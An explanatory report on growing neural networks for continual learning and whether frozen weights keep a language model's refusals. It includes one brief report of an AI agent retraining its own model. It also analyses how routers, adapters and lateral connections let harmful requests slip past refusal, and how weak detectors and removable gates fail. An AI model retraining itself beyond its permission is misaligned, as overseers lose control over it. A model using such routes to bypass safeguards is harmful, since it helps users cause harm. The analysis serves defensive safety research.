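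Progressive networks did about as well as full fine-tuning on Atari and somewhat better on the Pong variants. In the mazes, their mean score was 491% but their median was only 115%, so a few mazes account for most of the gain. A control with a random frozen column, which has the extra size of a progressive network but nothing learned from earlier tasks, scored 134% on the Pong variants. This suggests that size alone explains part of the benefit there. Retraining only the output layer of a frozen network failed badly on these tasks.

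The team also measured where transfer happened by estimating how strongly the agent's choice of action responded to small changes in each feature, then comparing the columns layer by layer. An agent that moved from Pong to horizontally flipped Pong reused the old visual layers but had to relearn the layer that turned vision into action. When the second game was noisy Pong, the agent relearned some of the vision too.

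Transfer could also hurt performance. In the Atari games, results were worst when the new column depended entirely on the old visual features and learned none of its own, and best when new features supplemented the old ones. Rusu and colleagues suggest that reusing old features may quickly lead to a mediocre solution that training then fails to escape.

Malagón and colleagues later got results less favourable to progressive networks. They trained agents on ten playing modes of Space Invaders in sequence, then on seven modes of Freeway, another Atari game. As one baseline, they fine-tuned the latest model on each new mode and kept a copy. The copies had an average success rate of 0.99 on Space Invaders and 0.81 on Freeway, compared with 0.71 and 0.47 for progressive networks. On 20 simulated robot-arm tasks, the rates were 0.37 for the copies and 0.41 for progressive networks, a small difference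 given how much results varied.

Fine-tuning may have had an advantage because modes of one game are so similar that the previous model is already close to a solution, whereas a progressive column starts from random weights. But progressive networks did better on the Pong variants, which were also similar. The evidence doesn't show that lateral connections reliably work better than fine-tuning a copy.

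### How fast the network grows

A small example shows where the extra weights come from. Suppose each column takes 100 inputs and has two hidden layers of 50 units and 10 outputs. With simple lateral connections and no bias terms, a column's own weights number

$$100 \times 50 + 50 \times 50 + 50 \times 10 = 8{,}000$$

A new column also needs 3,000 lateral weights for each older column, with $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$ going into its second hidden layer and $50 \times 10 = 500$ into its output. The first hidden layer needs none because every column already receives the input.

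| Column | Own weights | Lateral weights | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 33,000 |

Three separate networks would need 24,000. For $K$ columns the total is

$$N(K) = 8{,}000\,K + 3{,}000\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

The second term grows with the square of $K$. Ten columns need 215,000 weights, and 50 need about 4.1 million, ten times as many as 50 separate networks would need. Running the newest column also requires computing every older column's features first, so answers get slower as the network grows.

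*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) describes the growth in a progressive network's parameters as linear, while Rusu and colleagues call it quadratic. The number of units grows linearly with the number of columns, but the number of weights grows quadratically if each new column connects to all the older ones.

Schwarz and colleagues trained a progressive network on 50 handwritten alphabets, one at a time. It ended with 108 million parameters, many of them in the lateral connections, and an average accuracy of 86.5%. Fifty separate networks reached 88.3% with 5.7 million parameters in total, about one-nineteenth as many. The features learned from earlier alphabets therefore gave no benefit in accuracy on this collection.

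Much of the added capacity also appears to go unused. Rusu and colleagues found that Atari agents with more columns used a smaller share of the features in their older columns. These agents also depended less on the newest column's features, and on fewer of them. The researchers concluded that it should be possible to prune many lateral connections or add smaller columns, but left this for later work.

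Freezing protects what a progressive network learns first, but later tasks may suffer if their columns are too small. *Scalable and Order-robust Continual Learning with Additive Parameter Decomposition* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2019) tested a slim version of the design, training it on photographs of house numbers, then on 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10), then on 100 (CIFAR-100). The network kept its accuracy on house numbers but reached only 41.6% on the 100 kinds of object, compared with 67.2% for a separate network. The final network took up 64 MB, only 7 MB more than the original, so the later tasks had little capacity of their own and depended heavily on features learned from house numbers. When the order was reversed, so that the 100 kinds of object came first, the network reached the full 67.2% on them.

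### Dynamically expandable networks

A dynamically expandable network (DEN) adds units only when the existing ones are not enough. Yoon, Yang and colleagues designed it in response to progressive networks, which add the same number of units for every task, however easy or familiar (*Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks*, 2017). DEN also retrains part of the old network, so it protects against forgetting in a different way from progressive networks.

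The network learns its first task with a penalty on the absolute value of every weight. The penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, so each unit stays connected to only a few units in the layer below. This makes it possible to tell later which units a task depends on.

**Selective retraining.** When task $t$ arrives, the algorithm adds an output unit for it and trains only that unit's connections to the top hidden layer, again with a penalty that leaves few of them non-zero. It then follows the non-zero connections down from the new output to find every unit it can reach, and retrains only the weights in that subnetwork.

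**Expansion.** If the loss on the new task is still above a threshold $\tau$, the algorithm adds $k$ units to each layer and trains only their weights, $W^{\mathcal N}$, by minimising

$$L(W^{\mathcal N}) + \mu \lVert W^{\mathcal N} \rVert_1 + \gamma \sum_g \lVert W_g^{\mathcal N} \rVert_2$$

The constants $\mu$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the two penalties. Each group $g$ contains all the incoming weights of one new unit. The last term tends to push all the weights in a group to zero, and the algorithm then deletes that unit. So $k$ is an upper limit on the number of new units, and an easy task may leave only a few.

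**Splitting.** Retraining can change what an old unit responds to. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects a zebra's stripes and then shifts when the network has to recognise striped T-shirts. The algorithm trains the network on the new task with a penalty for moving away from the old weights, then measures how far each unit's incoming weights $w_i$ have moved:

$$\rho_i^t = \lVert w_i^t - w_i^{t-1} \rVert_2$$

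If this drift exceeds a threshold $\sigma$, it splits the unit into two copies so that the old and new tasks can each have a suitable feature. It then briefly retrains the network.

The algorithm timestamps each added unit with the task during which it was added. When the network later performs task 3, it uses only units from the first three tasks. New units therefore cannot disturb old tasks, even if they connect to the same outputs.

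The researchers tested DEN on three collections of images. The first had 62,000 rotated handwritten digits on noisy backgrounds, with ten tasks that each required telling one digit from the rest. The second, CIFAR-100, had 60,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object, divided into ten tasks. The third had 50 tasks and 30,475 pictures of 50 kinds of animal. DEN performed about as well as a separate network for each task, while using 18.0% of those networks' combined capacity on the digits, 60.3% on CIFAR-100 and 11.9% on the animals.

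This is the source of the often-quoted range of 11.9% to 60.3%. The percentages are relative to the combined capacity of separate networks, one for each task, so DEN isn't necessarily smaller than one ordinary network. With 50 tasks, 11.9% is roughly the capacity of six networks, assuming they are all the same size.

Yoon and colleagues (2019) give exact accuracies for another test on CIFAR-100, in which they divided the 100 kinds of object into either ten tasks or 20 tasks of related objects. Network size is relative to one base network.

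| Method | Ten tasks: size | Ten tasks: accuracy | 20 tasks: size | 20 tasks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network per task | 1,000% | 63.8% | 2,000% | 61.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 100% | 53.7% | 100% | 47.8% |
| Progressive network | 171% | 54.9% | 271% | 50.8% |
| DEN | 181% | 57.4% | 191% | 51.1% |

At these sizes, DEN beat the progressive network by 2.5 points on ten tasks and did about the same on 20, but it fell well short of separate networks on both. DEN had earlier matched separate networks on CIFAR-100 using 60.3% of their capacity. Here it had only about 18% in the ten-task test and 10% in the 20-task test, so a network that grows only when needed is still less accurate when kept small.

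### Why DEN's protection is weaker

DEN's selective retraining changes weights that earlier tasks use. Its timestamps hide new units from those tasks but do not undo changes to old units, so the equation that guarantees a progressive column's output stays the same does not hold for DEN.

Splitting limits forgetting but doesn't rule it out. A unit that drifts by slightly less than $\sigma$ stays shared, and many of these changes can add up across a network. The test also compares each unit only with its state one task earlier, so over ten further tasks a unit could end up nearly $10\sigma$ from where it began without triggering a split. And $\sigma$ limits how far the weights move, which may be a poor guide to how much the output changes.

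In their test on the handwritten digits, Yoon and colleagues tracked performance on the first, fourth and seventh tasks as training continued. The complete DEN showed no noticeable decline, while a version without timestamps declined slightly. DEN also outperformed the progressive network on the later tasks.

By contrast, Xu and Zhu (2018) found in *Reinforced Continual Learning* that DEN lost some accuracy on the first task over time, while the progressive network lost none. They attribute DEN's loss to its retraining of old weights. They were promoting a rival method, but the finding is consistent with how DEN works. They also found that DEN's performance depended heavily on its many thresholds and penalty strengths, so it might forget more or less with other settings.

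Their rival method freezes all the weights learned so far, as a progressive network does, but limits growth by training a second network, through trial and error, to choose how many units to add to each layer. On CIFAR-100 it needed 42% fewer parameters than a progressive network and 53% fewer than DEN. However, the search is slow. On ten versions of a digit task with shuffled pixels, training took 34,583 seconds, compared with 21,686 for DEN and 452 for a progressive network.

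Because DEN allows later training to change units that old tasks share, performance on an old task can improve or get worse. A small average drop in performance may be acceptable for a skill such as image recognition, but a developer who needs exactly the old behaviour cannot rely on DEN to preserve it.

### Isolation without growth

Parameter isolation can work without enlarging the network. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) makes room for new tasks by pruning, which means setting the least important weights to zero. Mallya and Lazebnik started with VGG-16, an image network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They pruned the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer and retrained the rest to recover accuracy. They then froze the retrained weights and trained the pruned ones on a new task. To add further tasks, they pruned the newly trained weights and repeated the process.

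For each task, PackNet stores a mask that records which weights to switch on. A later task can use the frozen weights of earlier ones, but an earlier task runs with all later weights switched off, so its output stays exactly the same. Mallya and Lazebnik also had to freeze the bias terms and running averages after the first round, because all tasks share them and changing them would alter earlier tasks' outputs.

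Pruning the network to make room for new tasks increases error on the old one. Error on the original 1,000 kinds of object rose from 28.4% to 29.3% with half the weights removed and to 30.9% with three-quarters removed. It then stayed the same as the network learned to distinguish bird species, car models and kinds of flower. With three-quarters removed, the network's error on cars was 15.8%, close to the 14.0% of a separate network. The finished system took up 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks.

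But because PackNet keeps the network's size fixed and protects the weights that old tasks use, each new task has fewer free weights to learn with. VGG-16 has about 134 million weights in the layers concerned, and pruning half of them frees 67 million. If each new task then keeps a quarter of the free weights, about 50 million remain after the first and 37 million after the second. With less free space, error on cars rose from 16.0% when they were the first new task to 19.9% when they were the third.

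Progress & Compress (Schwarz and colleagues) also keeps the network's size fixed, using only two columns, but it does not preserve older tasks exactly. In the progress phase, an active column learns the new task while receiving features through lateral connections from a frozen column, the knowledge base. In the compress phase, the active column is frozen and the knowledge base learns to imitate its outputs on the new task, while elastic weight consolidation protects the older tasks. The active column can then be reused for the next task.

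The knowledge base can forget because every compress phase changes it, so merging the columns into one network loses the guarantee against forgetting. Compression still preserved a great deal. On the 50 alphabets, the knowledge base averaged 70.3% accuracy after one pass through the sequence and 82.8% after five, while fine-tuning with no protection reached 26.2% in one pass. The progressive network reached 86.5% in one pass but needed about 160 times as many parameters.

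### Choosing a column

Progressive networks, PackNet and DEN all need a label that identifies the current task. A progressive network uses the label to choose a column, PackNet to choose a mask, and DEN to choose which units to leave out. Rusu and colleagues list this requirement among the limitations of progressive networks. In their experiments, the label was available because they knew which game the agent was playing. Eight years later, Malagón and colleagues still assume that the agent has information about when one task ends and which one comes next, and they describe this as the usual assumption.

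A system can instead infer the label with a router, the rule or small network that decides which column handles an input. Expert Gate, which *Context Channel Capacity* describes alongside progressive networks, trains a separate expert for each task and a gate to choose among them. But a router can choose the wrong column, and preserving the right one doesn't help if the input never reaches it. *LibContinual* (2025), which presents a software library for comparing continual-learning methods, reports that many methods of this kind perform poorly without a supplied label. Chatbot requests arrive without labels, so a router may send a harmful request to a column that never learned to refuse.

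## Does a guarantee against forgetting cover refusal?

A frozen column in a progressive network keeps giving the same output for every input, as long as it runs alone. If column 1 is a safety-tuned language model that refuses 99% of a set of harmful requests, it will still refuse 99% of them after the network has learned 50 more tasks.

Rusu and colleagues designed progressive networks to solve a number of independent tasks, and for such tasks this is all the protection anyone needs. An agent that plays Pong with column 1 loses nothing if column 2 is hopeless at Pong. Refusal is different because it is a condition on the whole system: someone who wants instructions for a crime needs only one column to supply them. If $F^{(k)}(x)$ is the output of column $k$, a system keeps its refusals only if

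$$F^{(k)}(x) \text{ is a refusal for every harmful } x \text{ and every column } k \text{ that might answer it}$$

Freezing column 1 preserves whatever refusal behavior it had already learned, but guarantees nothing about the other columns. Rusu and colleagues trained agents to play games and did not discuss refusal, so applying their guarantee to it is an inference from the design. The rates and scores in the worked examples below are invented.

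### What a new column inherits

A new column can read the old features through lateral connections, but Rusu and colleagues describe it as "free to reuse, modify or ignore" them. Training on the new task settles which it does. Suppose column 1 has a feature $h$ that is large for harmful requests and close to zero for all others. In each training step, the lateral weight $u$ that carries this feature into the new column changes by

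$$\Delta u = -\eta\,\delta\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the receiving unit's input. On harmless examples $h$ is almost zero, so $u$ stays near its random starting value. The column learns its task without learning what to do when the feature is large. Real features are seldom this clean, but a loss computed only on harmless examples gives no reward for refusing harmful ones.

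The new column doesn't receive the old column's decision either, because column 2's output layer takes input from column 1's last hidden layer, not from its output scores. Refusal seems to depend heavily on the end of the network. Guo and colleagues argue that pretraining gives a model its internal features for harmful content, and that safety training mainly connects those features to a refusal at the output. They measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in part of the final layer. After training on 100 ordinary examples, that sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. A new column has its own final layers, so it would have to learn its own connection from harmful content to refusal.

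Lateral connections could even make matters worse. A pretrained model contains a lot of information about dangerous subjects, and safety training teaches it to withhold that information. Column 2 might use the column 1 features that encode the information without having learned to withhold it. The two columns together could then give a harmful answer, even though column 1 alone would refuse and column 2 alone would have too little information to give one.

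Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar result for AI agents. In the counterexample, a forbidden capability requires two others, and two agents have one each, so each agent is safe alone but the pair is not. Spera, who works for a company and has a provisional patent on the methods, acknowledges that the example is deliberately minimal and that computer security has long known of similar cases. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents proven safe separately can be unsafe as a group. They also show that when a language model can use a general-purpose computer, even if its weights never change, no algorithm can predict in every case whether it will run a program equivalent to a known dangerous one. Neither paper concerns progressive networks, but both give reason to doubt any argument that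 a system is safe because part of it is.

How much this matters depends on how the enlarged system produces its answers.

### When the old column answers

If column 1 answers every request, the system refuses exactly as it did before, but it has none of the new skills because the added weights go unused.

Using column 1 only some of the time creates another problem. The guarantee covers column 1's output for a given input, and a chatbot's input includes the conversation so far. If column 2 wrote the earlier replies, column 1 has to continue a conversation that it might never have produced. The handover could even come in the middle of a response. Qi and colleagues found that a safety-trained model often continues a harmful answer that someone has started for it, so column 1 might continue one that column 2 started.

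Designers therefore have to decide how much text to pass from one model to the other. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the developer documentation for a service that can retry a blocked request on another Claude model, describes two options. If the first model's response was already streaming to the user when the block came, the second model continues from the partial text. If the response was not streaming, the second model starts again without seeing any partial text.

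### When a router chooses

Suppose a router sends some requests to each column. Let $r$ be the share of harmful requests that reach the new column, and let $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ be the two columns' attack success rates (ASRs) on the requests they receive. Then

$$\text{ASR} = (1-r)\,a_{\text{old}} + r\,a_{\text{new}}$$

If the old column complies with 1% of harmful requests, the new one complies with 60%, and 30% go to the new one, the result is

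$$0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 18.7\%$$

The old column is as safe as before and accounts for only 0.7 points of the total. If the 30% are the requests about the newly learned domain, the ASR in that domain is 60%, much higher than the average. An attacker who discovers which wording leads to the new column can expect the same rate on any subject.

A more accurate router might not help. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) analyses classifiers that have to work without a task label, and splits the probability of a correct answer into two factors:

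$$P(\text{class} \mid x) = P(\text{task} \mid x) \times P(\text{class} \mid x, \text{task})$$

On this account, identifying the task more reliably improves the final answer. But a harmful chemistry question belongs to the chemistry task, so a router that classified subjects perfectly would always send it to the chemistry column. To protect refusal, the router must route by harm as well as subject.

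The closest experiments use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that harmful requests consistently activate particular experts, and that switching those experts off weakens refusal even though every weight stays the same. The researchers then trained three such models on 5,500 ordinary Alpaca examples. As the routing of harmful requests drifted steadily away from the original, the models gave more harmful answers. In a harsher test, with harmful examples in the training data, a penalty on this drift cut the share of harmful answers from 62% to 5% in one model, so the drift was likely a cause of the damage.

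*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tests the same dependence by restoring models' original routing. The researchers did this on adversarial prompts, using models that full fine-tuning had made safer against them, and the share of harmless responses fell by 38 to 46 percentage points. It fell by only 4 to 6 points in models trained with the paper's own method, which repairs the experts themselves. Experts sit inside the layers of one network, and in these studies training could change them along with the router, so the numbers do not apply to separate frozen columns. The results do show that a system's refusals can depend on which part handles the request.

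### When new parameters add to every output

LoRA adapters and similar designs have no separate columns to choose between. The new parameters contribute to every answer, whatever the request.

Suppose the original model, given a harmful request, scores its best refusal opening at 14 and its best compliant opening at 4, which is a refusal margin of +10. The new parameters lower the first score by 5 and raise the second by 7, a contribution of −12:

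$$m_{\text{after}} = 10 + (-12) = -2$$

The model now favours compliance, even though every old weight is intact. Models convert scores to probabilities exponentially, so a margin of $m$ makes the best refusal opening $e^m$ times as likely as the best compliant one. In this example, the odds go from about 22,000 to 1 in favour of refusal to about 7 to 1 against. Guo and colleagues saw added parameters override refusal in a real model when they trained LoRA adapters on enough ordinary examples.

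A strict limit on the new parameters would restore a partial guarantee. If they can change any token's score by at most $B$, the margin can fall by at most $2B$, so the first token still favours refusal wherever the old margin was above $2B$. With $B = 4$, the first token still favours refusal for a request with a margin of +10, but may not for one with a margin of +6. The same limit restricts useful learning, because the new parameters could never overturn a choice that the old model preferred by more than 8. It also doesn't protect requests that the old model only narrowly refused, which are most likely to need protection.

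### Handing harmful requests back

A good reply is that a progressive network still contains the original model, including the features it used to recognise harm. A gate could use those features to send harmful requests to column 1 and the rest to column 2. False alarms would matter fairly little, since a harmless request sent to column 1 would usually still get an answer, just without the new skill.

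The features such a gate needs seem to exist. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a model's internal state has separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The researchers added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the internal state along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". *HARC* (2026) found the same separation in five model families, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions diverged most in the late layers.

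Evidence on whether these features survive further training is mixed. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, training a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal judgement of harm. But in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, similar training rotated the harmfulness directions by an average of 20.4 degrees, even with the paper's defence in place. This disagreement doesn't matter for the old column, because freezing it prevents its features from rotating. A gate trained on those features would keep receiving the kind of signal it was trained on, which is an advantage of growth over fine-tuning.

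*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) presents a working gate of this general kind. A side network, with 3–4% as many parameters as the main model, takes the main model's features as input through connections much like lateral ones and scores each prompt for harm. Prompts above a threshold get a refusal, and the unmodified model answers the rest. A second network generates the side network's weights from the main model's average internal activity on some sample prompts, so no one has to train a new gate for each fine-tuned model. In tests on versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on data sets the second network had never seen, harmful responses fell from 19–31% to below 1%, while task accuracy stayed within 1% of its earlier level on average. However, the frozen model in *HyperSafe* is the fine-tuned one, so the experiment doesn't establish that the original model's features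 would be enough.

Anthropic hands requests from one whole model to another in a commercial product. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, at its launch in June, passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable's own responses, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The older model's role differs from column 1's in the proposal. Anthropic chose it because it is less capable of helping with a dangerous task, and it has its own safeguards for requests that it should also refuse.

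### What the gate has to recognise

With the same invented rates as before, a gate that catches a share $c$ of harmful requests gives

$$\text{ASR} = c \times 1\% + (1-c) \times 60\%$$

To keep the ASR at 2%, it has to catch about 98.3% of them.

Detectors often reach that level on familiar data but fall far short of it on other data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained simple detectors on the frozen features of several models. The detectors were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets used in training. But a detector for Llama-3.1-8B that scored 99.5% on familiar data recognised only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. In the worked example, a gate that caught 29% would leave the ASR at 42.9%.

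The researchers traced the failure to the detectors' reliance on superficial cues. They made harmful requests harmless by replacing only the dangerous content, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example, but the detectors still labelled most of the new requests harmful. Accuracy largely recovered when a language model rephrased these harmless requests in a different style. The detectors also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words.

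*HyperSafe* did much better on unfamiliar collections. Its harmful training examples came from one collection, balanced across categories of harm, and it also worked on two others. Good training data may therefore solve part of the problem. But these collections consist of general harmful requests, and a system that has just learned a new domain will also receive specialised ones. Aliev and colleagues warn that a general-purpose filter may miss harmful responses triggered by newly learned domain patterns. The features may also differ. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that the harmfulness direction can vary between risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent.

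The gate also has to handle requests unlike any in its training data. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that classifiers that can't detect novelty tend to assign unfamiliar inputs to existing classes. Sending everything unfamiliar to column 1 would be cautious, but column 2 would then rarely be used, because most requests in the new domain are unfamiliar when judged by column 1's features. The gate has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones within the new domain, and it will probably need examples from that domain to do so.

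Checks also need to cover more than the user's latest message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's classifiers review everything the model reads, including its memory, files and web search results.

### New skills bring new hazards

Column 1 learned to refuse the requests that its developer considered dangerous at the time, but that list can change as a system becomes more capable. For example, Claude Opus 5 answers biology questions under safeguards similar to its predecessor's, because Anthropic judged it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so Anthropic gave it stricter classifiers, which send sensitive requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design back to Opus 5.

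The same thing could happen between columns. Suppose column 1 has little training in toxicology and answers questions about it vaguely, so its developer never trained it to refuse them. Column 2 then learns the subject in depth. A gate that blocks only the questions column 1 would have refused would let column 2 give detailed, dangerous answers, even though every old refusal is intact.

Routing such a question to column 1 would still reduce the danger, because column 1 lacks the information needed to help. But someone first has to identify the hazard and train the gate to recognise it, and they have to do this again after the network learns each new skill. Preserving the old weights doesn't remove the need for this work.

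### Freezing keeps the mistakes too

Because column 1's mistakes are permanent, a wording that gets it to comply with a harmful request will keep working for as long as the column is in use. The column will also keep refusing the harmless requests it refuses now, even after the developer changes its policy.

Policies change, sometimes within weeks. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so it could release the model while refining its safeguards. Staff then rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In testing, the update cut biology-related handovers to a less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic could do this because the rules were in a separate classifier that it was free to retrain.

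A progressive network could follow the same plan, with stable refusals in column 1 and changeable rules in the gate. But the gate would then keep learning, and the guarantee would not cover it. Training it to recognise a new hazard might make it worse at recognising an old one, which is the original forgetting problem on a smaller scale. Still, the gate would be a small network with a single job, so it would be easier to test than a whole language model, and its developer could keep all its training examples.

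### Who can unfreeze the weights?

Rusu and colleagues describe frozen weights as "constants for the optimizer", the part of a training program that computes updates. A weight stays frozen only because whoever runs the program excludes it from the updates, and unfreezing it usually takes a line or two of code. A company that hosts the model can keep column 1 frozen by letting customers train only the new column. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can retrain column 1, remove the gate or connect users directly to column 2.

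*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) accepts the same limitation in a related design. The method switches off parts of a single model for some users, so that a vetted security researcher and an anonymous visitor can get access to different capabilities. It assumes that users can send requests and see outputs but can't alter the weights, because the gating "does not withstand weight adaptation".

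Irregular observed an agent retraining its own model. Frozen columns would have stopped it only if something outside the agent's control had enforced the freeze. A developer who wants to preserve refusal can freeze the old weights to avoid overwriting them by accident, but also needs access controls to prevent deliberate changes.

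## How are language models grown without changing what they already do?

Adding a full column for each task would add another network with billions of weights to a language model every time. Most designs instead add smaller parts inside the existing network. These designs freeze the original weights, as progressive networks do, but don't have separate outputs for each task, so the new parts can affect every answer.

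Many of them start with function-preserving growth, which means adding parameters so that the enlarged model at first computes exactly what the old one did. If $\varphi_0$ stands for the starting values of the new weights, then

$$g_{\theta,\varphi_0}(x) = f_\theta(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

This gives training a stable starting point, but the equation no longer applies once the first training step moves the new weights away from $\varphi_0$. The guarantee for a progressive column, by contrast, holds however long training lasts.

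Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, a block computes

$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad y = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

Both parts add their results to what they receive, so a new part that outputs zero changes nothing.

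| What is added | What stays frozen | Same output at the start? | When the new part is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter | All original weights | Yes | Always, unless the operator removes it |
| One adapter per task (O-LoRA) | Original weights and earlier adapters | Yes | Always, with all the others |
| Extra transformer blocks | All original blocks | Yes | Always |
| Extra experts | Old experts, sometimes the layers they share | Depends on the design | When a router picks it |
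| Copied MLP units | All original weights, or only some | Yes | Always |

### LoRA adapters

The smallest common form of growth comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Take a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. The adapter adds two matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

The number $r$, called the rank, is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the output is unchanged. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and the adapter would never learn.

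In GPT-3, the largest model that Hu and colleagues adapted, an attention matrix has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or 150,994,944 weights. An adapter of rank 4 has

$$4 \times (12{,}288 + 12{,}288) = 98{,}304$$

weights, 1,536 times fewer. With adapters on two of the attention matrices in each block, the file for one task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

A small adapter can still change a layer's output a lot, because its rank limits the number of independent directions in which the output can change but not the size of the change. Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA approaches full fine-tuning as the rank rises. At full rank, $BA$ could be any matrix, including one that cancels $W_0$, so freezing $W_0$ does not limit what the sum $W_0 + BA$ can become.

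An operator can keep the adapter separate or merge it by storing the single matrix $W = W_0 + BA$. Removing a separate adapter is easy and restores the original model exactly, and a server can choose different adapters for different requests. A merged adapter adds no delay when the model runs, but recovering the original model then requires a saved copy of either $W_0$ or the adapter, which can be subtracted from $W$.

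Merging an adapter also changes the weights that the next round of training freezes. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado merged each finished adapter before training another, so any refusals lost in the first round were also missing from the model frozen for the second.

### One adapter per task

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, adapted LoRA to a sequence of tasks. Their method, O-LoRA, trains a new adapter for each task, freezes the earlier ones and adds them all together:

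$$h = W_0x + B_1A_1x + B_2A_2x + \ldots + B_tA_tx$$

All the adapters stay on, so the system needs no task label when it answers. To limit interference, O-LoRA pushes each new adapter to work at right angles to the old ones. In the notation of *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025), the loss for task $t$ becomes

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_{i<t} \lVert B_i^{\top} B_t \rVert_F^2$$

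The columns of $B_i$ are the directions in which adapter $i$ can change the layer's output. The penalty is the sum of the squared dot products between old and new columns, so it is zero when every new column is at right angles to every old one. Because this is only a penalty, training can leave some overlap if that helps with the new task.

A new adapter can change the model's final answer even if its changes to a layer's output are at right angles to the old adapter's. Suppose a layer outputs three numbers, and the old adapter changes only the first while the new one changes only the second. The new adapter leaves the old one's contribution alone, but the next layer uses all three numbers, so its input still changes.

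The team tested O-LoRA with T5-large, an older language model, on a standard set of text-classification tasks and on a longer sequence of 15 tasks. The figures are average accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one.

| Method | Standard set | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, retrained on every task | 43.7% | 1.6% |
| New adapter per task, earlier ones frozen | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| O-LoRA (the same, plus the penalty) | 75.8% | 69.6% |
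| Separate model per task | 70.0% | 78.1% |
| One model trained on all tasks together | 80.0% | 76.5% |

Adding and freezing adapters accounted for most of the improvement, and the penalty contributed another 8 to 9 points.

A second test is more relevant to refusal because it measured general abilities the model had before the sequence began. LLaMA-7B scored 37.5% on MMLU after the researchers tuned it on Alpaca. They then trained it on the classification tasks. With a new adapter per task and all earlier weights frozen, its score fell to 28.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. With O-LoRA's added penalty, it fell only to 33.6%.

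Wang and colleagues did not test refusal. Their penalty compares new adapters only with earlier adapters and has no term for the base weights $W_0$. It would therefore not directly protect refusals the developer trained into the base model, but it could help if the developer taught refusal in an earlier adapter.

### Extra blocks

Another way to grow a transformer is to make it deeper. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) enlarged the pretrained model LLaMA2-7B from 32 blocks to 40. It divided the blocks into eight groups of four and placed a copy of each group's top block directly above the original. In each copy, it set the last matrix of both the attention part and the MLP part to zero, so both parts output zero and the block passes its input through unchanged.

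Setting the rescaling step's weights to zero would also stop the block from changing the model's output, but *LLaMA Pro* shows that those weights would then receive no gradient and could not learn.

The researchers froze the 32 old blocks and trained the eight new ones, about a billion weights, on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. CodeLLaMA-7B is a useful comparison because Meta made it by training all of LLaMA2-7B's weights, mainly on code.

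| Test | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA Pro | CodeLLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.9 | 47.9 | 31.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.6 | 77.9 | 60.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.5 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13.1 | 28.7 | 33.5 |

LLaMA Pro kept its general skills and more than doubled its programming score. CodeLLaMA programmed better than LLaMA Pro but lost a lot of general ability. The comparison isn't quite fair, since CodeLLaMA trained on 500 billion tokens, over six times as many as LLaMA Pro.

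Other runs went less well. When the team enlarged Mistral-7B in the same way, its math score rose from 39.2 to 50.6, but MMLU fell from 62.7 to 60.6. When they trained eight new blocks for LLaMA2-7B on legal text, MMLU fell to 41.7, barely above the 41.1 from fine-tuning every weight. A large LoRA adapter kept MMLU at 44.3 but learned less about law.

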